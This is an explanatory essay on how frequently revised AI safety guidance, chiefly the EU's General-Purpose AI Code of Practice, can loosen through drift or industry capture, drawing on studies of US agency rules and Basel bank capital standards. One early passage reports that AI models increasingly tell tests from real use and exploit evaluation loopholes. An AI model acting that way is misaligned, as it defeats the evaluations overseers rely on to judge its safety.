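# How continuously revised AI safety guidance drifts toward industry preferences, and what could prevent it

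## What continuously revised AI safety guidance is and what counts as capture

Most guidance on the safety of frontier AI models (the most capable models at a given time) is in documents that no legislature has voted on. AI companies help to write these documents, and their authors expect to revise them often. For example, the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to reassess their own safety policy whenever they have reasonable grounds to think it inadequate, or every 12 months, whichever comes sooner. If the next edition left out "or every 12 months", a list of changes could describe the edit as a simplification, but a company would then have to reassess its policy only after deciding for itself that something was wrong.

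A loosening is any change that requires less of firms. Drift occurs when changes accumulate in one direction over many revisions or interpretations, whatever the cause. Capture is the narrower charge that the industry itself moved the rule away from the public interest, and it takes much more evidence to establish.

### Soft law, and why it keeps changing

Soft law is lawyers' term for rules that are not legally binding in themselves but still shape conduct, such as guidance, codes of practice and technical standards. A company can depart from soft law without breaking the law, though a regulator may then question it more closely.

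Soft law is easier to revise than a statute, and those who write it for AI have many reasons to revise it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. For example, according to the report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Companies can therefore keep meeting a testing requirement after it has stopped measuring what it was meant to measure.

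Regulators cannot easily make these revisions alone, because developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. The experts who drafted the EU code's safety chapter described a similar shortage in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised the staff of the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the code, but warned that nobody there had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

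EU law accordingly gives companies a place in the drafting. *Article 56* of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up codes of practice, while civil society organisations, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process". The law's explanatory text also gives civil society a weaker role than companies, since *Recital 116* (Mishcon de Reya) has the AI Office consulting it "where appropriate". Company participation brings knowledge into the drafting, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's part in writing codes and standards could dilute the constraints in them.

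### The EU code, US guidance and company frameworks

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code) on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. The code describes one way for providers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, which applies to these providers generally. Its safety and security chapter covers Article 55, which adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones.

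The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) calls the code non-binding, but it has legal consequences. Both the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives that the Act created, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that does not sign must show compliance some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues state in the code's opening lines. The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's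 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Act's original text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* reproduces, allowed the Commission to give a code general validity across the Union. This would have brought the code closer to binding law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may still impose common rules.

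Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now names 21 full signatories plus xAI, and at least one company on an earlier Commission list, Accexible, is missing. The Commission updates the list in place, so a reader of the current version cannot tell who has left or why.

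In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance, most importantly its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and works with developers on voluntary standards. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

Developers also write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. The EU code requires each signatory to its safety chapter to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business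 days of confirming it. State of the art means the best practice currently available, so the standard changes as practice changes.

### The revision cycle

Continuously revised guidance goes through a cycle of evidence, drafting, consultation, publication, interpretation and review. The evidence comes from developers' own tests, incident reports and outside research. Drafters turn this evidence into text, then consult the people the text affects, usually several times. For example, when the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out, all stakeholders in the code's plenary could join working group discussions. Model providers and member-state representatives also had dedicated workshops, and the chairs planned more for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

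A published code has a fixed text that companies can sign, but it has to be interpreted for as long as it applies. The safety chapter directs readers to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, and the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, so that the code is applied coherently. In one early interpretation, the AI Office announced that if signatories had not yet implemented every commitment, it would not necessarily regard them as having broken the code and would treat them as acting in good faith. That allowance is reasonable for a text only weeks old, but it shows how much the AI Office can decide through interpretation without changing the text.

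The AI Office has promised to review the text at least every two years, and it will invite signatories to sign each updated version. At each review, much of the evidence on how the requirements have worked will come from the companies that had to meet them.

Outsiders can compare two published editions line by line, but tracking how the guidance was interpreted over two years is much harder because answers to frequently asked questions, taskforce discussions and enforcement choices are rarely collected in one place.

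### Five ways a requirement can loosen

A requirement loosens when it covers less, imposes a weaker duty, demands less proof, is checked less strictly, or takes effect later. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act clearly loosen requirements in three of these ways. Those changes are easy to see because they were made openly to binding law, but guidance can loosen in the same ways with far less notice.

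Scope is who or what a requirement covers. The Act classes certain AI "safety components" as high-risk, and the amendments narrowed that term to exclude systems that their provider intends solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation. Strength of duty is how firmly a requirement binds. Companies that supply or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate; they now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. On timing, Gardhouse and colleagues report that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Deadlines in guidance could slip in the same way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU code requires a company to report a serious incident within 2 to 15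 days, depending on severity. A later edition of the code could lengthen that range.

Proof is what a company must show before a regulator accepts that it has done enough. Under the EU code, companies are often expected to meet at least the state of the art, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with a less advanced method. Changing "conclusively" to "reasonably" would make the exception much easier to use. Checking is about who verifies the company's account. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with two exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises them: the company has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it could not secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. "Reasonable efforts" is open to interpretation and could mean anything from one unanswered email to a months-long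 search.

These categories describe only the direction of a change, and a single revision can contain changes in both directions. The 2026 law also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, and it gave the European Union's AI Office powers to inspect company premises and order access to certain AI systems.

### When loosening amounts to capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture too readily, often from nothing more than the fact that an industry did well out of a rule. They define capture as the consistent or repeated redirection of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging it should therefore:

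- offer a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning one that others can contest and show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted with the intention of producing the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in enacted statutes, so that capture means policy serving industry instead of statutory intent. For the EU code, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act provide a usable standard. It is imperfect because the legislature can amend those articles, as it amended other parts of the Act in 2026. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have approved through elections is less likely to be capture than deregulation an agency starts. By that reasoning, the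 three changes of 2026 are less likely to be capture than identical changes in a guidance note would be.

Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a high bar for capture by requiring evidence of intent. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older such a body got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected. They regard the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the airline business, as perhaps the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, yet even there they find the evidence of industry action and intent elusive. They accept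 that their standard will miss some real capture, but think overdiagnosis is the more common mistake. The missed cases will tend to be those where lobbying leaves few traces, which may well include small edits to technical guidance.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. The distinction depends on a regulation's effects, so one written entirely to suit an industry could still be weakly captured if it did some net good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, evidence that companies had weakened a code would usually be a reason to repair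 it and only rarely a reason to abandon it.

Learning can look like capture. If a safety test stops working because models recognise it, dropping the test reduces what companies must do and does the public little harm. Industry may have lobbied for the change and may profit from it, but policy has not moved away from the public interest. The AI Act's computing threshold is a current example. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, yet they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the number or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. A higher threshold would narrow the scope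 and please many developers, but it would also fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which concerns capabilities at the frontier. Without evidence of another cause, such a change would count as learning.

The softer literacy duty is harder to classify. The official reasons refer to stakeholders' experience and the burden on smaller companies, but include no finding that the old duty had failed to improve literacy. Cost can be a good reason to relax a rule, but it is different from evidence that the rule failed, and the companies that bear the cost tend to be the ones that raise it.

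Making rules stricter can also be a form of capture. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for the kind that makes rules weaker than the public interest or the legislature's intention requires. Older scholarship worried more about entry barriers, where established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to meet them. Outside evaluations and yearly reassessments are a heavier burden for a small AI developer than for Google, and the EU code allows for simplified compliance by smaller firms. But an unequal burden is not evidence of who wanted the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large US textile firms stopped seeking changes to limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and concluded that they valued the barrier to new entrants. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law could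 also explain why the limits remained stable.

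## How small concessions add up over many revisions

Guidance for frontier AI stays open to change, whereas American textile firms could stop arguing about cotton dust once the limits had settled. The EU code is reviewed every two years, and the AI Office can reinterpret it at any time in between, so companies keep getting chances to ask for slightly weaker requirements. Each request may be reasonable and each concession small, but together the concessions can leave the code much weaker.

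### Who can afford to attend every round

The classic explanation of capture goes back to the economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler. As Engstrom (2013) summarises it, the same interests can win systematically because some groups have concentrated stakes in a rule while others have diffuse ones, and because some groups find it harder to organise. This can happen without corrupt officials.

Suppose a set of changes to a code would save one large developer €5 million and cost 200 million people ten cents each, or €20 million in all. Finding the changes, working out what they mean and writing a response costs €50,000. The developer will pay that, but no individual would pay it to save ten cents. A charity could oppose the whole set on the public's behalf for the same amount. But if the changes arrive in 20 separate revisions, the charity needs about €1 million, because a small change takes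 almost as long to find and understand as a large one. The developer also spends about €1 million, but is still about €4 million ahead. The charity has to raise its money from donors, who each gain almost nothing.

A company can also lose an argument many times and still get what it wants, because each revision gives it another chance. Revisers usually start from the current text and ask what should change, so once they have deleted a requirement, anyone who wants it back has to propose it as a new burden. If a proposal to delete a requirement has a 10% chance of succeeding at each revision, and nobody restores the requirement once it is gone, its chance of surviving 20 revisions is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

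### Information capture

Regulators get much of their information from companies, which makes it more expensive for everyone else to take part. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) defines information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the costs of handling it, to gain control over regulatory decisions. A company may do this deliberately, but Wagner argues that it can also happen when nobody is trying to manipulate the process, and even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure.

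The problem starts because US agencies must consider everything people submit during a public consultation, with no limit on how much they send. American appeals courts, by contrast, restrict the length of a brief and even its margins and font size. Companies respond with letters, meetings, technical memoranda and petitions. As the file grows, a charity has to spend more to follow it and finds the dispute harder to explain to donors. Some groups give up, occasionally halfway through. Without opponents to pick out the weak claims, officials have a one-sided record and face the threat of lawsuits mostly from industry. Wagner suggests that this pressure probably affects some of their choices, not that they give in on every point.

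Industry can have far more access to regulators than other groups do. Wagner cites a preliminary study of the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before the EPA published each proposal, it had on average 153 recorded communications with industry, nine with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Major newspapers mentioned only about 15% of the 90 emission standards in the study. The contact figures measure access, not influence, and they are incomplete because the agency had no general duty to record contacts at that stage.

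Companies can also keep negotiating after a rule is final. The political scientist Cary Coglianese found that 35% of significant EPA rules under two environmental laws faced a court challenge. The challengers voluntarily dropped nearly half of these cases, which suggests that many ended in settlements. A trade association's lawyer told Coglianese that the association filed some suits just to go back to the agency and "basically kind of renegotiate the regs". Another lawyer compared the process to a second rulemaking, open only to those who cared enough to spend the time.

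Steven Croley, another legal scholar, is more optimistic. He argues that agencies can adjust for biased information because a company's opponents will quickly rebut it, and that few important decisions escape public attention entirely. Wagner replies that Croley's main case studies all began with lawsuits by public interest organisations, so opponents were present from the start. Wagner accepts that highly visible rules can escape information capture, and that the effects of capture are impossible to separate from those of other problems, such as shrinking agency budgets.

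The argument applies only partly to AI guidance. The EU code's drafters did not work under American rules on public comment, and a voluntary code gives companies less to challenge in court. But AI guidance probably depends on companies' knowledge at least as much. If the AI Office is as short of specialist staff as the code's drafters described, it will struggle to tell which technical objections matter.

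### A worked example of drift

Suppose a code starts with a stringency score of 100 and each quarterly revision removes 1% of the stringency that remains. After n revisions the score is 100 × 0.99^n. These numbers are invented and do not estimate what has happened to any real code.

| Revision | Score | Fall from previous version | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 95.1 | 1% | 4.9% |
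| 6 | 94.1 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 90.4 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 81.8 | 1% | 18.2% |

An overseer who demands an explanation whenever a single revision lowers the score by more than 5% would never ask for one, even though the code loses almost a fifth of its stringency over five years. An overseer who applied the same threshold but compared each revision with the original text would step in at the sixth revision, after 18 months.

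Real revisions are less regular, which makes drift harder to establish. Suppose instead that the score falls by an average of one point per revision, with a standard deviation of two points. If the changes are normally distributed, nearly a third of revisions will make the code stricter, and a company could truthfully cite them as evidence of balance.

If each revision brings an expected fall of one point, with a standard deviation of two points, the expected fall after n revisions is n points. If the revisions are independent, their variances add up to 4n, so the standard deviation of the total is 2√n. A common rule of thumb treats a result as distinguishable from chance when it exceeds two standard deviations, here 4√n. The expected fall exceeds that only after more than 16 revisions, or more than four years at four revisions a year.

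Four years is optimistic. The actual total is equally likely to be above or below its expected value, so at 16 revisions the test would miss a real downward drift half the time. For an 84% chance of detecting it, the expected fall must exceed the threshold by one standard deviation. That requires n = 6√n, or 36 revisions, which takes nine years.

Comparing the code with a fixed baseline does not remove this difficulty. With the same random variation and no drift, the standard deviation of the code's score after 20 revisions is about 8.9 points, so the code would end up more than five points below its starting score about 29% of the time. The comparison would correctly show that the code had become weaker, which is worth knowing whatever the cause, but not that anything had pushed it in that direction.

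The model leaves out a good deal:

- A single score hides trade-offs, such as a narrower scope in return for stricter checking.
- Revisions are rarely independent. A company that has won one delay may ask for another, and a serious accident may reverse several concessions at once.
- Formal editions of guidance seldom appear every quarter. At one edition every two years, 20 revisions of the EU code would take 40 years, so drift at the model's pace would have to come mainly through interpretation.
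- The same words may protect people less as AI models become more capable, so guidance can weaken in practice while its score stays at 100.

The model also assumes the average fall of one point without explaining it. Finding out whether repeated revision actually loosens rules requires evidence.

### What happened to 183 American rules

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) examines what US agencies do to their rules after issuing them. It covers four complete sets of rules: the EPA's chemical testing rules and its air pollution standards, workplace safety standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The researchers started with 183 original rules from the mid-1970s onwards and traced 462 revisions to them through the official record. For each revision, law students noted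 how the agency described it, what reason it gave and whether it had consulted the public. The researchers also read the full history of three rules in each set.

The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once and made about 2.5 revisions per parent rule. More than 99% of the revisions happened outside the formal reviews that Congress and successive presidents had ordered. Only a third went through formal notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's responses. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that how much such comments influence agencies is disputed, but people cannot comment on a proposal they never see.

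Many of the revisions were trivial, but the label an agency gave a revision was a poor guide to its importance. OSHA published one "correction" that changed "of" to "or" in a table, and another that changed "should" to "shall" in a safety standard for concrete construction, apparently turning advice into a legal requirement. The second change made the rule stricter, but a change from "shall" to "should" would be just as easy to overlook.

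The EPA's chemical testing rules are the closest of the four sets to AI safety guidance, because they require companies to test their own products. The agency revised all of them, and nearly three-quarters of the revisions recorded agreements it had already negotiated with manufacturers. Three-quarters of the revisions also extended a deadline. An extension typically lasted about a year, but successive extensions sometimes delayed compliance by five or six years. The EPA revised its rule on fluoroalkenes, a family of chemicals, five times in six years without notice and comment. Wagner and colleagues thought each round looked relatively minor but the combined effect appeared significant.

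Outsiders would have struggled to follow these changes. The EPA often published only the new words, sometimes a year or more after they took effect. In one notice, it announced that it had approved nitrogen as a control gas and a treatment time of 18 to 19 hours for part of a test, but it didn't include the previous requirements or the reason for changing them. To tell whether the test had become easier, a reader would have needed an old copy of the rule. Even the researchers' baseline was partly arbitrary, since nearly half of the parent rules from OSHA and the FCC were themselves revisions of earlier rules.

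As a pilot for later work, the researchers also coded whether each change made a rule weaker or stronger. A high proportion of the revisions to the EPA's testing rules appeared to drop, scale back or postpone requirements. So did a majority of OSHA's revisions, though the pattern was less pronounced. Most FCC changes fitted neither category, and the rest were split fairly evenly between weaker and stronger. The researchers had not yet checked the quality of this coding, so the results are suggestive at best.

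The differences between agencies roughly fit the theory that rules drift towards whoever takes part in revising them. Different kinds of broadcasters have opposing interests and good lawyers, and the FCC had some diverse input on the record for 63% of its revisions. Industry dominated the revision of the chemical testing rules. But the programmes also differed in other ways, including how technical they were and whether the agency faced legal deadlines, and four programmes are too few to separate these explanations.

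OSHA is a harder case for the theory. Trade unions were active there and went to court over two of the three rules studied closely, yet most of the coded revisions still weakened or delayed something. Industry was not always the reason. OSHA repeatedly suspended the part of its formaldehyde standard that required employers to inform workers about hazards, while it argued with White House officials over a paperwork law. Workers lost that protection for about three years partly because of a dispute within the government, which counts as drift but not necessarily as capture.

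### The case that revision is learning

Repeatedly revising a rule also lets a regulator discover its own mistakes. The EPA changed its standard for solvent cleaning machines partly because it had misunderstood how some of them worked. US fisheries officials relaxed limits on catching swordfish in one region because the limits had worked and the population had grown. Both changes eased requirements on an industry, but neither clearly harmed the public.

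Easy revision may make regulators bolder. Wagner and colleagues suggest that an agency can worry less about issuing a strict rule if it knows that companies will report serious problems and that it can respond quickly. By the same reasoning, drafters of an AI code might include a test of uncertain value if they could remove it a year later, but leave it out if they had to get the code right for ten years. An agency that waits for complaints also doesn't have to re-examine rules that work well.

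The weakness of this defence is that complaints come mainly from one side. Developers will notice at once if a required safety test wrongly flags harmless models, and they will produce evidence. If the test wrongly passes dangerous models, nobody may notice until something goes wrong, and the people at risk may never learn that the test exists. Drafters who accepted only well-founded complaints would therefore correct the errors that made the code too strict and leave most of the errors that made it too lax. The code would loosen even though every change was justified. The legal scholar Colin Diver similarly predicted in 1983, in a passage that Wagner quotes, that error correction would favour the interests that regulated firms and enforcement officials champion, and undervalue those of unorganised beneficiaries.

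Reviews held on a regular schedule, rather than in response to complaints, can partly correct this bias. US law requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards against new science every five years, which provides a regular opportunity to consider evidence for stricter standards. The EU code's review every two years could serve the same purpose if the AI Office looks for requirements that are too weak as well as those that companies find too burdensome.

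Counting the changes that loosen a text will not show whether they came from learning or from one-sided pressure. Wagner and colleagues warn that a looser rule may reflect important new information, and that an agency may adopt a suggestion it once rejected because experience has shown the suggestion to be correct. Distinguishing the two would take several kinds of data about each change.

The timing of the evidence can help distinguish learning from pressure. If drafters are learning, concessions should follow information that was unavailable when they wrote the previous version. In some of the OSHA and EPA cases, the agency based its revision on information it should already have had when it made the original rule. This makes learning from experience a less convincing explanation, though it does not prove pressure, because the agency may have overlooked the information the first time.

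To check for bias toward industry, a researcher would need to know about rejected requests as much as accepted ones, including who asked for each change, in which direction, and with what evidence. If drafters accept most industry requests for looser terms but few equally well-supported requests for stricter ones, they are applying a double standard. Equal acceptance rates would still not rule out bias if few people had the resources to ask for stricter terms.

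The third kind of data concerns what happened after the revisions. If regulators remove requirements because of what they have learned, protection should stay roughly intact, and they should sometimes find that a concession was a mistake and reverse it. If they readily reverse strict requirements but almost never reverse concessions, they are correcting only one type of error.

Few agencies keep records that would support such a comparison. Wagner and colleagues had to rely on the agencies' own explanations of what prompted each revision, and they thought these explanations probably understated political pressure. For most of the revisions they studied, they found it difficult or impossible to judge from the published information whether the process or the result was sound.

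## How industry influence enters the drafting of guidance

Agencies rarely publish enough to show why they changed a rule, but many publish the draft, the final text and the letters they received in between. Researchers have used these records to study who takes part in drafting and whether the final text is closer than the draft to what those participants asked for. Most of this work concerns binding American rules and international banking standards. Research on AI policy is newer and has mostly examined who takes part.

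### Comments on published drafts

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence also increased with the business share of comments. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) reports that businesses submitted over 57% of the comments in that sample, nongovernmental organisations 22% and public interest groups 6%.

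*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found less influence. The earliest studies found little evidence that businesses had a disproportionate effect, and studies that used software to analyse large volumes of comments found at best weak associations between what commenters requested and what the final rules contained. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will survive a lawsuit while keeping control of their own policy. Counting how often an agency mentions industry's comments would therefore overestimate industry's influence.

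### Contacts before a draft exists

Studies of comments begin with the published draft, so they miss any influence on the draft itself. Wagner, Barnes and Peters tried to measure that earlier influence by studying 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollutants, nearly all the rules of this kind that the agency issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students went through the index of each rule's official file and recorded who had contacted the agency, how and when. Wagner had cited a preliminary version of this study in 2010.

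The EPA logged an average of 178 contacts with outside groups before it published a proposal, about 170 of them with industry. Of the industry contacts, 84 were informal, such as letters, phone calls and meetings, and 86 were written exchanges that followed formal requests for information, so about half happened because the EPA needed data. The article reports at least 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups, but its own averages of 84 and 0.7 give a ratio of about 120.

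Officials have good reasons to talk to companies early. If a final rule differs too much from the proposal, American courts may require a second round of public comment, so agencies try to have the rule nearly finished before they publish the proposal. They also need to know how the industry works. One EPA official, whom Wagner and colleagues quote from Cary Coglianese's interviews, said that officials working alone would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

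Companies have equally good reasons to get involved early. A corporate official told Coglianese about spending some nine months turning the company's internal design and operating practices into a draft regulation. The company gave the resulting 300-page document, full of technical data, to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". The EPA presumably got a rule that at least one company could follow, but the agency also started from that company's view of what was reasonable.

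Industry still dominated after the EPA published its proposals, submitting an average of over 81% of the comments. It commented on all 90 rules, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. The students then coded the EPA's own account of the significant comments and its responses. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed the rule in response to about 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. Rules with more industry comments also tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

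The coding has serious limits, most of which Wagner and colleagues acknowledge. The EPA's accounts generally did not name the industry commenters, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for each weakening change and public interest groups for each strengthening one. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. Their coders also often disagreed. The reliability score for the number of changes that favoured the public interest, for example, was 0.36, well below the researchers' benchmark of 0.75. Coding errors could not easily explain such a large imbalance, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

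Public interest groups were more evenly matched with industry after the rules became final. The researchers found petitions or lawsuits over 20 of the rules. Industry alone filed in nine cases, public interest groups alone in four, and both in seven. By then, however, public interest groups were contesting a text that industry had helped shape from the beginning. In an earlier EPA rulemaking on wood preserving, 267 individuals and groups commented, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active until then but did not join the litigation, even though it directly undercut positions they had won.

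### Why a correlation does not prove capture

An agency that judged every comment on its merits could still have made mostly changes that weakened the air pollution rules, because most of the comments it received came from industry. The public might still have been worse off, but the cause would be unequal participation rather than favouritism by officials.

Industry comments can also change a draft because they are right. If a draft AI code told developers to repeat a safety test within 24 hours of every model update, and several developers showed that the test takes three days to run, the drafters would be right to extend the deadline. A researcher classifying the change would record an industry request followed by a weaker requirement, just as they would if the drafters had given in to pressure.

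Some of the correlation may also come from the rules themselves. A complicated and expensive rule gives companies more to comment on, and it probably contains more mistakes to correct. The air pollution data offer some support for this. The number of changes in industry's favour also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, which were presumably not asking for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues think this happened because rules that attracted more comments from one side also attracted more from the other. A study by Haeder and Yackee of rules under White House review has the same problem. It found that more lobbying went with more extensive changes, according to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Lobbying may have caused the changes, but lobbyists may also have concentrated on rules that were likely to change anyway.

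The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The difference could reflect a double standard, but Wagner and colleagues offer two other explanations. Public interest groups may have asked for more ambitious changes. Deleting a requirement is also legally safer for an American agency than adding one, because companies can complain that they had no chance to comment on an addition. If the legal explanation is right, the procedure pushes rules toward weaker requirements, whatever officials want. Drafters who publish several versions of an AI code can partly avoid this by putting a new requirement in the next draft and asking for comments on it.

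A weak correlation would not show that the agency was free of industry influence either. If industry has already shaped the first draft, it has little reason to ask for changes later, and a comparison of the draft with the final text will show almost no influence. Wagner and colleagues had no record of what the EPA intended before it spoke to anyone. The comparison could also overstate industry's influence. They suggest that officials may expect pressure and so begin with a very strict proposal, in which case some of industry's apparent victories were concessions the agency had planned from the start.

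In *When Does Finance Win?*, Commain (2022) concludes that a group had influence only if the policy moved, it moved in the direction the group wanted, and the group's lobbying caused the movement. Most studies of comments establish at most the first two. Even all three would not prove capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the change might have served the public.

### The dispute over bank capital rules

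Researchers have studied the causal question unusually closely in the case of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that sets international standards for bank capital. Capital, which is largely shareholders' money, absorbs losses before a bank defaults. It costs banks more than debt, so even a slight reduction in the requirement can be worth billions to a large bank. The committee revises its standards through successive drafts and consultations, and the standards take effect through national rules, so the committee resembles the drafters of AI codes more closely than the EPA does.

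*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that large international banks captured both the Basel II standards of 2004 and the Basel III standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Lall used committee documents, press releases and interviews to trace individual provisions from the first proposal to the final text. The table lists five of these provisions.

| Provision | First proposal | What industry asked for | Result |
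|---|---|---|---|
| Credit derivatives (Basel II) | A separate capital charge | No charge | No charge, from September 2001 |
| AAA-rated securitised assets (Basel II) | A risk weight of 20% | Lower weights | 7% for banks using their own risk models |
| Core capital (Basel III) | A significantly higher minimum | A low minimum | A rise from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets |
| Leverage ratio (Basel III) | A minimum ratio of capital to total assets | A non-binding ratio | A ratio of 3%, non-binding until at least 2018 |
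| Short-term liquidity (Basel III) | A minimum stock of easily sold assets | A wider definition of these assets and milder stress scenarios | Both changes |

The securitisation rule shows how much a single number can matter. Securitised assets are bundles of loans that banks cut into slices and sell to investors. A risk weight is the share of an asset's value that counts when a bank works out how much capital it needs. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, a bank holding €100 million of AAA-rated slices would have needed €1.6 million of capital at the 20% weight in the 1999 draft. At the final weight of 7%, it needed €560,000, about a third as much. Two lobby groups had called the original weights excessive or too stringent. The committee halved the weights for banks that used their own risk models, then kept cutting them over the next two years. The weights for other banks, most of them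 smaller, stayed at the 1999 level.

Lall's explanation is that the large banks got involved first. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for major banks, was pressing for changes in November 1997, ten months before the committee announced a review of its standards. One of the institute's founders was a former chairman of the committee, and its managing director was a close friend of the chairman who oversaw most of the work on Basel II. American community banks got involved around 2001, when they saw the second draft. An official of one of their associations told Lall that by then the part they most objected to was "already set in stone".

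Lall's later paper, *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* (2014), gives more detail on why early proposals survive. Turning an idea into a draft of several hundred pages takes so much research and negotiation that drafters are reluctant to discard the result, and the experts who wrote the draft may have lobbied for the idea themselves. The advantage of being early should be smaller if an informed outside body, such as a legislature, can reject the finished text. In principle, the AI Board had a chance to do this when it assessed the EU code, but by Lall's reasoning such a check is effective only if the reviewers understand the technical details.

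Public attention can also reduce the advantage, at least for a while. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries took over bank capital reform and told the committee to make the rules stricter. The head of the Institute of International Finance complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". The committee published demanding proposals in December 2009. Then economic growth resumed, public interest faded, and the committee worked out the details in private. Lall finds that the large banks regained their influence at this stage.

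The concessions that followed are hard to explain entirely as learning. The institute predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output by 3.1% by 2015. In August 2010 a study by the committee and another international body estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. A month later the regulators decided against significantly higher requirements. They may have had other reasons for caution, including a fragile recovery, but their own evidence had weakened the case for leniency.

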